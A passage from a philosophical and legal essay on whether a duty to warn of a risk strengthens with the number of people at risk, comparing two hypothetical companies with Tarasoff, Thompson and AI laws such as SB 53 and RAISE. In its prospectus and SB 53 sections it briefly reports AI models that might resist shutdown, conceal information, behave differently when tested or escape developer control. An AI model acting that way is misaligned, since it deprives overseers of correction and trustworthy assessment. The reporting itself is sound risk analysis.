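| It would cause existing people pain or death | Yes |
| It would cause them psychological trauma | Yes |

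On Scanlon's view, people can object to a principle only because of what it does to them. Rosa can't object, and neither can civilisation, because it isn't a person. It seems to follow that if everybody freely decided not to have children, and nobody minded, humanity could end without anyone acting wrongly. Many people will find this conclusion hard to accept, but it doesn't excuse B, because B's event would kill 8 billion people against their will.

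Knowing that everyone will soon die may be more traumatic than it sounds. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one respect, than our own. He asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live to an old age but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. Looking for a cure for cancer or writing a novel might begin to seem pointless. He thinks that if humanity were about to end, we would find it much harder to care about other things than we do now, knowing only that we will each die.

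However, Scheffler's argument concerns people who know what is coming. If B keeps quiet, nobody lives in dread, and if the event happens, nobody is left to mourn. The warning itself might upset people. In the two-company example, this would soon pass because the warning removes the danger. A warning that barely reduced the danger could leave billions of people living with the thought of extinction. That counts against telling them, but Scheffler describes certain extinction, not a 1% or even a 10% chance of it, and people may prefer to know.

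A woman might also object to what would happen to the things she cares about, whether or not she lived to see it. If A's product kills a man, his children will outlive him and his colleagues can finish his work, but if B's event kills her, her children will die too and her work will be lost. Each of B's victims therefore has a stronger complaint than A's victim, and she can make it entirely on her own behalf.

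Even if she minds the deaths of her two children as much as her own, her complaint would be only three times as strong as his. The flat rule limits what B must pay to $13,000, however many people are at risk. (Regulators would value removing one person's 1% risk of death at $130,000, and B need pay only a tenth of that if it may count its own losses at ten times their impartial weight.) A complaint three times as strong would raise the limit to $39,000, still far below $1 billion.

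### A warning or a bunker

Frick's reason comes closest to making B's duty different in kind from A's, because it has a different basis and doesn't grow gradually with the number of people at risk. A company that endangered everyone would have this reason, but one that endangered 99% of people might not if the survivors could keep humanity going.

A difference in kind need not make the duty stronger than every other duty. Great paintings may be valuable for their own sake, but few people would leave someone in a burning gallery to save a painting. Frick's reason also supports preventing extinction, which isn't the same as warning anybody. Suppose B could spend its $1 billion on a bunker instead. If the event happened, 10,000 people would survive inside and eventually repopulate the Earth. Humanity would be safe, but everyone outside the bunker would still face a 1% risk of death, and the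 expected number of deaths would fall by only 100, from 80 million.

If B cared only about preserving humanity, the bunker would do as well as the warning. Utilitarians who accept Bostrom's estimate would slightly prefer the warning, because both options save 100 trillion expected future lives and the people now alive add less than a millionth to that total. If the warning had a one-in-100,000 chance of failing and the bunker had none, these utilitarians would have to choose the bunker.

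Each person outside it could reasonably complain that B had paid to save humanity and left her in danger. Her complaint doesn't depend on Rosa or on the value of the species. B might owe her a warning, whereas it is doubtful that anybody can owe something to humanity as such, any more than to a painting. (To whom B owes its duty also affects how many wrongs it commits.)

Frick's reason could still matter when the claims of living people leave the decision in doubt. On Curran's reasoning, for instance, B should keep quiet about a one-in-a-million risk to spare ten people who would certainly die in a panic. The value of humanity gives B a reason to speak that doesn't depend on adding up 8 billion tiny claims, but B would have to discount this reason too, because the event almost certainly won't happen. Frick's view doesn't settle how many lives a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity is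 worth.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You say no, of course. Häggström compares the driver to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. The model's potential benefits were far greater than saving five minutes, but Häggström thought Altman had even more reason for restraint, partly because he was putting 8 billion lives at risk and had asked hardly any of those people for permission.

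Häggström has some sympathy with the argument from future lives. At a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, counting future lives raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. But he now calls the argument "an impractical detour" in debates about AI, because he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now if AI may soon kill us and everyone we love.

The figures for B support his view. American regulators will spend $13 million to prevent one expected death, and at that rate a $1 billion warning is worth giving if it prevents about 77. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the risk of extinction must be at least about one in 100 million. If Bostrom's future people count as well, a risk of one in 130 trillion is enough. For someone who accepts full aggregation, the living alone therefore justify B's warning at any risk above the first figure. Future people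 are needed to justify it only when the risk lies between the two figures, and nobody can estimate the chance of extinction that precisely.

Häggström is also wary of expected values when risks are very small. He thinks the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction deserve serious weight, but he isn't prepared to forbid the risk on that ground alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept their *Faust parameter*, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström objects that such a limit can't apply separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

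The Manhattan Project is a precedent for taking such a risk secretly. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and nobody had told the public about the question.

Häggström doesn't think that everyone should have a veto over such projects, since this would stop almost any large undertaking. He would accept the consent of a well-informed electorate in elections where AI risk was a central issue. People can't consent to a danger they haven't heard of, so B has a reason to tell them about it, and B could not satisfy it by building a bunker. This reason applies only to people who can hear the warning and respond to it. The man whom A endangers is one of them, and he could object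 just as fairly that nobody asked him.

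## Does a silent company commit one wrong or billions?

The man Company A endangers can object that nobody asked him, and so can each of the 8 billion people Company B endangers. If each objection corresponds to a separate wrong, Company A commits one wrong by staying silent and Company B commits 8 billion. But people can also act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular.

A duty is owed *to* someone if breaking it wrongs that person, who may then resent it, demand an apology or forgive. That person need not be the one who benefits from the duty. Kiesewetter (2023), in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, imagines that Alan promises Carlos to help Belma move house. If Alan stays in bed, Belma has to carry the boxes, but Alan owed it to Carlos to help. Other duties seem to be owed to nobody in particular. A rich man perhaps ought to give to charity, but he may choose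 which one, so no poor person can claim that he owed her the money.

### Anscombe's patients

In her 1967 note *Who Is Wronged?*, Elizabeth Anscombe considers what follows if Foot's doctor gives the whole drug to one patient and the other five die. She thinks each of the five could demand only that the drug go to him rather than be wasted. Since it wasn't wasted, she concludes that the doctor wronged none of them. "And if no one was wronged, what injury did I do?" she asks, speaking as the doctor. But she thinks he would wrong all six if he left the drug on the shelf.

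The number of people wronged therefore isn't proportional to the number of deaths. A doctor who lets all six people die wrongs all six, but one who saves one person and lets the other five die wrongs nobody. Munoz-Dardé explains that there can be a duty to save without a duty to save *you*. She allows that a doctor might act wrongly without wronging anyone, but sees no reason to think that a doctor who saves only one does so.

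The doctor can tell each of the five that helping him would have meant taking the drug from someone else. B can't say this to a woman in Lima, because warning her would not have stopped anyone else from being rescued.

The doctor also did nothing to make his patients ill. The lecture notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* distinguish charity, which responds to people's needs, from justice, which respects their rights. Duties to help strangers usually belong to charity, but a promise or a special relationship can give someone a right to help. Creating a danger plausibly does the same. Each person B endangers could then complain even if B had been able to warn only some of them, whereas Anscombe's five patients could not. (Kiesewetter would give the patients a right too. He thinks that everyone in such a case has a right to be saved, and he bases a duty to save the larger group on those rights.)

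### Wallace's web of claims

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that everything we owe to other people has the structure of a promise. In an interview for APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he gives the example of promising to comment on a friend's manuscript. The promise gives you an obligation to your friend, and your friend a matching claim against you. Wallace thinks strangers have claims too, even without a promise. A pedestrian has a claim that you not block her way, and future people have a claim that we not leave them an uninhabitable planet.

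Wallace works out what people can claim by using Scanlon's method of comparing individuals' objections, as Kumar explains in a review of the book, *The Moral Nexus* (2020). People's interests give them claims, and Wallace denies that we should treat those interests as quantities to maximise. If the woman in Lima has a claim to hear about a 1% risk of death, she would have the same claim if she were the only person at risk. B would owe 8 billion warnings, which it could deliver in one announcement.

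Wallace extends this even to charity. No poor person can demand that a particular rich man help her, but each can demand that he contribute his fair share to a common effort. Kumar finds it implausible that a rich man who gives nothing wrongs every poor person. He thinks that even if someone has wronged nobody, people can hold him to account for acting wrongly, because they had good reasons to reject any principle permitting what he did. If Kumar is right, B's silence could be a single wrong that 8 billion people have reason to condemn. But his objection is stronger in the rich man's case than in B's, because there is something B should have told each person it endangers.

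The philosopher Stephen Darwall's theory gives a different count. Lewis (2019), in *The moral nexus, by R. Jay Wallace*, explains that for Darwall, I owe it to every member of the moral community not to tread on your foot. A would then owe its one warning to as many people as B does, so counting the people owed couldn't distinguish the two companies. For Wallace, I owe it only to you not to tread on your foot, and other people who blame me do so by taking up your point of view.

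### Do more claims make a stronger duty?

Wallace thinks an obligation rules out an act rather than merely counting against it. If one woman's claim has already ruled out silence, another 7,999,999,999 claims can't rule it out any further. But she has a claim only if the warning doesn't cost too much, because Wallace holds that breaching an obligation of this kind is never permissible. If $1 billion is too much to demand for one man's sake, the man A endangers has no claim to the warning, and A's silence wrongs no one.

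Kiesewetter thinks that other considerations can override a right without cancelling it. He discusses Joel Feinberg's example of a backpacker who survives a blizzard by breaking into a locked cabin and sheltering there for three days. She acts permissibly, but she still infringes the owner's rights, so she should apologize and help repair any damage. Similarly, A might be entitled to keep quiet and still owe the man's family something if he died. This seems closer to what most people would expect of A than the view that the man had no claim.

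If rights can be overridden, their number might matter, because a consideration serious enough to override one person's right might not override the rights of 8 billion people. But that conclusion depends on adding the rights together. Someone who rejects aggregation can accept that B has 8 billion duties and deny that they combine into a stronger duty.

B's duty to warn is harder to escape than A's, whether or not it is stronger, because B has many such duties and A has only one. The man A endangers could release A by telling it that he never wants to hear about small risks to his life, as Carlos could release Alan. If half the people in the world told B the same thing, B would still owe a warning to the other 4 billion.

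### The same wrong, 8 billion times

Imagine 8 billion companies like A, each of which endangers a different person and keeps quiet. Together they commit as many wrongs as B, but most people would blame B far more than any one of them.

Numbers sceptics can explain this. Even if nobody suffers the total of many people's harms, B commits all of the wrongs. We can add up one company's wrongs without treating its victims as one person, just as we can add up the sacrifices a donor makes over her life. A man who has cheated fifty customers has a worse record than a man who has cheated one, although no customer was cheated fifty times. So B's silence could be a graver wrong than A's even if its outcome were no worse.

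The total still can't depend only on how many people B wrongs. A company that sends everyone on Earth an unwanted email perhaps wrongs 8 billion people slightly, but few people would think it worse than a murderer. Anyone who counts wrongs must therefore decide whether many small ones can add up to a large one, just as in the dispute over whether enough headaches can outweigh a death. B is an easier case because each of its wrongs is serious.

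Blame also depends on what people believe. Suppose an executive at A misreads a report, thinks the product endangers everyone alive and says nothing. She has put only one man in danger, so only he can resent her on his own behalf. But she has been as callous as anyone at B. How badly we should think of her depends on how many people she thought were in danger, even though the number she wronged depends on how many actually were.

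### Apology and compensation

Suppose someone could easily save you from being maimed and doesn't bother. Lewis explains that, on Wallace's view, you may resent this and demand that he try to make it up to you, and you are uniquely well placed to forgive him. The man A endangers can therefore forgive A completely, but the woman in Lima can forgive B only for what it did to her, so B would need the forgiveness of 8 billion people.

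Wallace thinks that what wrongs people is the failure to give their claims proper weight, not what happens to them afterwards. There is thus a 99% chance that B will wrong 8 billion people and kill none of them. They would all be entitled to an apology, and perhaps to some compensation for the risk. At the rate American regulators use, the figures would be as follows:

| | Company A | Company B |
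|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the risk, per person | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Total compensation | $130,000 | $1,040 trillion |
| Cost of the warning | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| If the danger materialises | A can compensate the man's family | Nobody is left to compensate |

Compensating the man would cost A much less than warning him. B would owe several times what the world economy produces in a year, which it could never pay, and it would have nobody to pay if the event happened. B therefore can't keep quiet now and plan to compensate people later.

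This makes the number of people matter without adding up their harms. A debtor who owes money to many people has to add up the debts, even if no creditor is owed the total. But B owes these debts only if its silence wronged each person, so the debts can't be used to prove that it did. The total also depends on putting a price on risk, and an apology might be a more fitting response than money to a danger that has passed.

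Lewis describes a milder kind of complaint that Wallace's theory leaves out. You invite a friend on a week's walking holiday, and he turns you down to go away with some newer friends. He is within his rights, but you may feel let down, and it would be fitting for him to make it up to you. The man A endangers might feel the same way about a company that could justifiably refuse to spend $1 billion on him.

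### A claim to have a say

Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, argues that people whose lives are at stake have a claim to take part in the decision, as well as a claim to help. Imagine that Ida is stranded on one island and Jon and Kay on another, and that a captain can reach only one island. Henning's argument runs as follows:

1. The captain should respect the three people's equal claims to a say in the rescue.
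2. To do this, he should give each of them as much influence as he can without favouring anyone.
3. Majority rule gives them that much influence.
4. If they all vote for their own island, Jon and Kay's island will win.

The captain saves the larger group because of the vote, not because two deaths are worse than one. He can't save all three people, but he can give each of them an equal vote, so he doesn't have to decide that some have a stronger claim to a say than others.

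The third step relies on a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. For choices between two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a definite result (possibly a tie), treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets one person's change of mind break a tie. Muñoz pointed out that people can be equal without being able to break ties, for example when everyone has a veto. Henning can answer that he asks for as much influence as impartiality allows, not just equal influence.

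If the three radio the captain to ask for a coin toss, Henning thinks the captain should toss a coin even if he considers it a mistake. If the captain can't contact them, he should do what he thinks they would choose. Henning compares this with a case in which your friend's house is burning. She has often said that she treasures her stamp collection. You phone her, but the line goes dead before she can tell you what to save. You should save the stamps, even if you think she would be better off with her diary.

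### Is a vote just another sum?

Counting votes looks a lot like adding up claims. Henning replies that he requires a fair procedure, and that saving more people is only its result. If the captain refuses to listen and heads for Jon and Kay, he violates all three people's claims, even if they had voted for that. On Henning's argument, this is no better than refusing to listen and saving Ida. The position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that nothing else favours saving Jon and Kay, and Henning allows that there may be other reasons to save them.

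Ben Saunders has proposed drawing one ballot at random, which would give Ida a one-in-three chance and let every vote affect the odds. Henning answers that if the odds matter, people should be able to vote on them too, and a voter could then exploit the system by exaggerating her preference. Suppose eight people vote to give the first island a 90% chance, and a ninth wants 80%. By voting for 0%, she brings the average down to 80%.

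When people stand to lose different amounts, Henning suggests giving those with less at stake a smaller vote, and those with very little at stake no vote. A person gets a vote if her stake is close to that of someone else who has one. This changes the verdict on the emergency agency that could prevent one death, a thousand paraplegias or a billion lost fingers. Paraplegia is close enough to death, and losing a finger is close enough to paraplegia, that everyone gets a vote and the agency should prevent the lost fingers. If it could prevent only the death or the lost fingers, the people about to lose fingers would have no vote and it should prevent the death. Henning sees no inconsistency, since different electorates can reach different decisions. But the dying man may well ask why other people's risk of paraplegia should lead the agency to save fingers instead of his life.

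Small children can't vote, and about 2 billion of the people B endangers are under fifteen. Henning would abandon his theory if it implied that these children didn't count. He prefers the view that they have the same right to a say as adults but need help to exercise it, though he accepts that this is controversial. If they don't have that right, the duty to save them must rest on something else.

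### Nobody can vote on a secret

Henning's article is about rescues, but his argument can be extended to warnings. If people have a claim to a say, B's silence violates the claim of everyone it could have told, even if B correctly guesses what they would have wanted. The captain may guess only when he can't contact the islanders. A company that could make an announcement but decides for itself what the public would accept is like someone who guesses about the stamps while his friend is still on the phone.

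On this extension of Henning's view, B would have a reason to tell people about a 10% risk even if the warning barely reduced that risk. A count of the deaths averted would not include this reason.

Under the extension, the people B endangers have no stronger claims than the man A endangers, and they might have weaker ones. If only his life is at stake, a vote would leave the decision to him. The woman in Lima would have one vote in 8 billion, so she loses far less influence through B's silence than he loses through A's. Henning could reply that both of them lose all the influence they were due.

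A claim to a say would also require more of B than a warning, because B could tell everyone about the danger and then ignore what they said. Henning limits his argument to rescues, in which everybody loses if no decision is reached, and doesn't claim that the many may vote to harm the few. If B told the world about its product and most people voted to accept the risk, those who voted against it could still object that the majority had no right to accept it for them.

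## Do laws and company policies on warning count heads?

Several laws require a company to tell someone about a danger. They differ in how many people must be at risk before the duty applies, and the warning does not always go to the people at risk.

### One woman in Berkeley

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' lawsuit, the psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

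In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that the parents of a woman killed by a patient could sue his therapists. Under the ruling, a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling people likely to pass the warning on, or calling the police.

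The duty applies in full when only one person is in danger. Professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right, so many warnings would be needless. The judges thought needless warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. They compared the harm a warning might do to the patient, which they considered conjectural, with the threat to the victim's life. This is close to Scanlon's method of comparing one person's objection with another's. But the judges also weighed the public's interest in confidential therapy against its interest in safety, and a great many people share those interests.

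### Some child in the neighbourhood

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court, the Supreme Court of California, considered whether there is a duty to warn when nobody knows who the victim will be. A county had released a violent teenager called James into his mother's care, although he had said that he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn the parents, the police or James's mother, because the boy belonged to a "large amorphous public group of potential targets".

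Threatening more people seems to have weakened the duty to warn, since the county would probably have had to warn the family if James had threatened only their son. Someone who measures claims ex ante, by the risk each person faces beforehand, could defend this. If James was certain to kill one of 200 children, each child faced a 0.5% risk, whereas a child he had named would have faced near-certain death. But one child would die in either case, and it is hard to believe that the county owed the neighbourhood nothing because it couldn't tell which child he would kill.

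The majority instead reasoned that general warnings don't work. California had about 315,000 people on probation, and warning about all the dangerous ones would produce so many notices that people would stop listening. Parents already tell their children to beware of strangers. The notices might also make it harder for offenders to start a normal life.

The majority also quoted an example from a law journal. Suppose one person in a thousand will kill, and a test classifies 95% of people correctly. If 100,000 people take the test, it will pick out 95 future killers and 4,995 harmless people. The article used this example to argue against locking up everyone the test picked out. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion and dissented in *Thompson*, objected that a warning is a much smaller imposition than detention. The figures support him, at least if a warning imposes little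 burden. Each person picked out would have a 1.9% chance of killing someone, nearly twice the risk that Company B imposes on each of its 8 billion victims.

Tobriner thought the county must protect people even when it doesn't know who the victim will be, and that this uncertainty should affect only how it protects them. A doctor whose patient takes a drug that makes driving dangerous has to warn the patient, even though the doctor can't know which pedestrians are at risk. Similarly, the county could have warned James's mother, who might have kept him away from small children.

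His dissent is more convincing than the majority's opinion, but even the majority's reasoning gives B little help. A general warning becomes less effective as other warnings multiply, regardless of how many people hear it. B would be making one announcement about an extraordinary danger, and nobody would have to wonder whether it applied to them. The majority also accepted that an agency may have to warn an identifiable *group* if it can do so effectively. And it repeated the principle, from a 1968 case about a foster mother, that people who create a hidden danger must warn those they endanger, which applies to A as well as B.

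### How many people are allergic?

American law counts people when a product harms only those who are unusually sensitive to it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow, a seller must generally warn about an ingredient if a "substantial number" of people are allergic to it. The *Restatement* gives no figure, but the injured person must usually show at least that others have the allergy too. The worse the reaction, the fewer people are needed for the number to be substantial.

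A rule that lets severity make up for numbers is roughly what someone who adds up harms would use. A face cream that gives one user in a thousand a rash might need a warning, and so might one that kills a much smaller proportion. If only one customer in the world were allergic, the seller would probably owe her no warning under this rule, even though an extra line on the label would cost little.

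A label that listed every conceivable reaction would be so long that few people would read it, and some would miss a warning that mattered to them. An extra line can therefore harm other customers, which makes leaving some reactions off less harsh than it seems. Under partial aggregation, this harm can count against adding the line because people who miss an important warning may die, but the mere nuisance of reading a longer label cannot.

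The polio vaccine cases seem to conflict with the allergy rule. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a 39-year-old man was paralysed by polio after taking an oral vaccine at a mass clinic in Montana. An adult's risk of catching polio from the vaccine was less than one in a million. A federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must warn people if the risk, judged by its severity as well as its likelihood, leaves them with a real choice to make. The man was about as likely to catch polio from the vaccine as without it, so he might reasonably have refused it. A doctor would normally weigh this up for a patient, but nobody at the clinic was doing so, so the manufacturer had to make sure that people knew of the risk. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), another federal court required a warning when the chance of harm was even lower.

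The judges in *Davis* justified the warning by appealing to each person's right to decide what risks to take with his own body. They could instead have added up the victims, since a vaccine that paralyses one adult in a million will paralyse about a hundred if 100 million take it. That right would be just as strong if only one man had come to the clinic, and it resembles the claim to have a say that Henning defends. It applies less well to B, because nobody can decline human extinction the way he can decline a vaccine.

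Congress has since changed the rule for childhood vaccines. Under a 1986 law, manufacturers are not liable merely for failing to warn patients directly, and health workers must hand out official information sheets.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have set an exact casualty threshold for the most advanced AI models. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

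Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their findings. If they use a model only inside the company, they send a summary of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and the public has no right to see it.

The 50-person threshold doesn't apply to every report. If a model escapes control and injures one person, the developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If such an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These incident reports are exempt from public-records law, though the state will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

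New York's very similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, notes that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers can now register with the state, and that Illinois has its own law starting in 2027. New York's attorney general has also set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. The act does not let people endangered by a model sue, whereas Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists.

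The European Union's legal definition of *systemic risk* does not specify a number of people. It refers to effects on public health, safety or society as a whole that can spread "at scale". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to comply with the law. A developer that signs it has ten days to tell the EU's AI Office after learning that its model was involved in "a death of a person". It has only two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody has died, so the shorter deadline applies to the harm that is more likely to spread. Signatories publish summaries of their risk assessments only if this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

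| Rule | Whose danger or injury triggers it | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* | One identifiable person's | The victim, or someone who can protect her |
| Allergy rule | A substantial number of people's | Buyers |
| *Davis* | Anyone's, if there is a real choice to make | People taking the vaccine |
| SB 53 and RAISE, new models | More than 50 people's, or $1 billion in damage | The public, in summary |
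| SB 53 and RAISE, models used internally | The same | A state office, in confidence |
| SB 53 and RAISE, loss of control | One person's | A state office, in confidence |
| EU code, serious incidents | One person's | The AI Office |

Suppose the danger at each company comes from an AI model that might escape control. Under these rules, A has no catastrophic risk to disclose, because only one man could die. B has one, but if it uses the model only internally, it can satisfy SB 53 by reporting the risk confidentially to a state office. Strangely, *Tarasoff* might require a therapist to warn one woman, while SB 53 doesn't require B to warn any of the 8 billion people it could kill. But California and New York forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so B couldn't publicly deny the danger.

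The developers' own thresholds have been much higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. These documents mainly commit the company to stronger safeguards when a model becomes capable of contributing to such harm. OpenAI also committed to publishing test results with its major releases, but a summary of those results is not a warning to the people at risk. SB 53 now requires both companies to publish a framework that covers dangers to more than 50 people, regardless of their own thresholds.

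### A warning to investors

In its September 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned potential investors of existential risks. The Straits Times reports that risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main part of the document, compared with 48 for the company's business. (SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, used about 38 of 277 pages for risks.) Anthropic mentioned models that might resist being shut down or conceal information. It added that a model may notice when it is being tested, which limits how well the company can judge the model's safety.

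The prospectus was not yet public at the time. Other people learned what was in it from reports by Reuters and the Financial Times (Milmo, 2026, *Advanced AI could pose 'catastrophic or existential risks to humanity', Anthropic warns*).

American securities law requires a company to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company owes this duty to people who might buy shares, and the duty protects their money. If a danger would kill both a man thinking of buying one share and his neighbour who has no savings, the company owes disclosure only to the man. The number of people at risk affects this duty only to the extent that their deaths would harm the business.

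The warning can still be useful to everyone else, since anyone can read a news report about it, and an admission made under threat of legal penalty is more credible than a speech. But companies write risk factors to protect themselves from lawsuits as well as to inform, so they tend to list what might go wrong without estimating how likely it is. Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10% was more useful to someone deciding how much to worry.

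### A report to the police

OpenAI faced a decision much more like the one in *Tarasoff*. In June 2025 it closed the ChatGPT account of a person who, in February 2026, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the attack, OpenAI said it had considered telling the police when it closed the account. It said it had decided not to because its standard for a referral at the time required a credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone, and it had found none.

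This standard depended on how likely and imminent an attack seemed, not on how many people might die, so a credible threat to one person would have been enough. OpenAI's policy resembled *Tarasoff* in that respect, although the court there was more willing to accept false alarms.

Unlike a single therapist, OpenAI also had so many users that even a low error rate could produce many false reports. If a service with 800 million users wrongly reported only one in 100,000 of them, police would be sent to the doors of 8,000 people who had done nothing. The *Thompson* majority's worry about too many warnings therefore has some force here, but it depends on how many people the company watches. It gives no reason to stay silent about a particular user once staff have read the messages and find them alarming, since one more report adds very little to the burden on the police.

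In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed a danger to everyone without saying who should do what about it. A report from OpenAI would have concerned one user, and the police could have investigated it. If the value of a warning depends on how much it reduces each person's risk, a report about a few possible victims may be worth more to each of them than a prospectus is to any of the world's 8 billion people.

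### What is special about 51?

The threshold in SB 53 seems to have come out of ordinary bargaining rather than an argument about where a moral difference lies. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that used more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists 100 deaths for the version that New York's governor first signed, and the final text has 50, like California's. Legislators could have made these changes without changing their minds about whether 75 deaths are catastrophic.

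The definition also doesn't fit any theory of aggregation very well. The threshold for people counts only deaths and serious injuries, so a million bruises would never reach it, which is consistent with partial aggregation. But the threshold for property counts small losses too, so stealing $2 from each of a billion people would cross it. (In New York, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count.) Someone who wanted to add up all the harms would also combine deaths and injuries with property damage. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would be worse than many that qualify, but it meets neither threshold.

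The words "single incident" matter even more. Suppose a model escaped its developer's control and killed 8,000 people in 8,000 separate incidents. The developer would have to report each death, but the risk of those deaths would not be catastrophic under SB 53, while the risk of one event that killed 51 people would be. California thus gives special attention to correlated risks, which Curran thinks create weaker claims than independent ones. A legislator could defend this without disputing her argument. Ordinary lawsuits and safety rules can deal with deaths that happen one at a time, because people notice the first few and can prevent the rest, which they can't do when one large disaster causes all the deaths.

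The revenue threshold has a clearer moral basis, because revenue indicates how much a company can afford to spend on assessments and reports. Scanlon's Rescue Principle likewise makes a company's duty depend on its size. Revenue doesn't indicate how many people are at risk, since a small developer can build a model as dangerous as a large developer's.

Administrative convenience can be a good reason for a cut-off. A regulator with a small staff can't study every danger, and studying minor ones leaves less time for serious ones. Companies also need to know in advance whether a duty applies to them, and "more than 50" is easier to apply than "a great many". Someone who held Taurek Lite, the view that numbers begin to count once the difference is big enough, could say that an exact legal number stands in for a vague moral boundary. But 50, about the number of people on a coach, would be an odd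 place to put that boundary.

Higher thresholds are easier to defend. An event that killed thousands could overwhelm a city's hospitals, and people would die whom doctors would otherwise have saved. An event that killed everyone would leave no one to help, pay compensation or learn from the mistake. But neither SB 53 nor RAISE has a second threshold, so the same duties to publish and report apply whether a single incident could kill 51 people or 8 billion.

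The legislators thought scale still matters there. Both laws state in their opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* likewise calls for more detailed reports when the risk is greater. On that principle, B would have to take far more care than a company whose model might kill 51 people. But the specific duties in SB 53 do not include telling more people.
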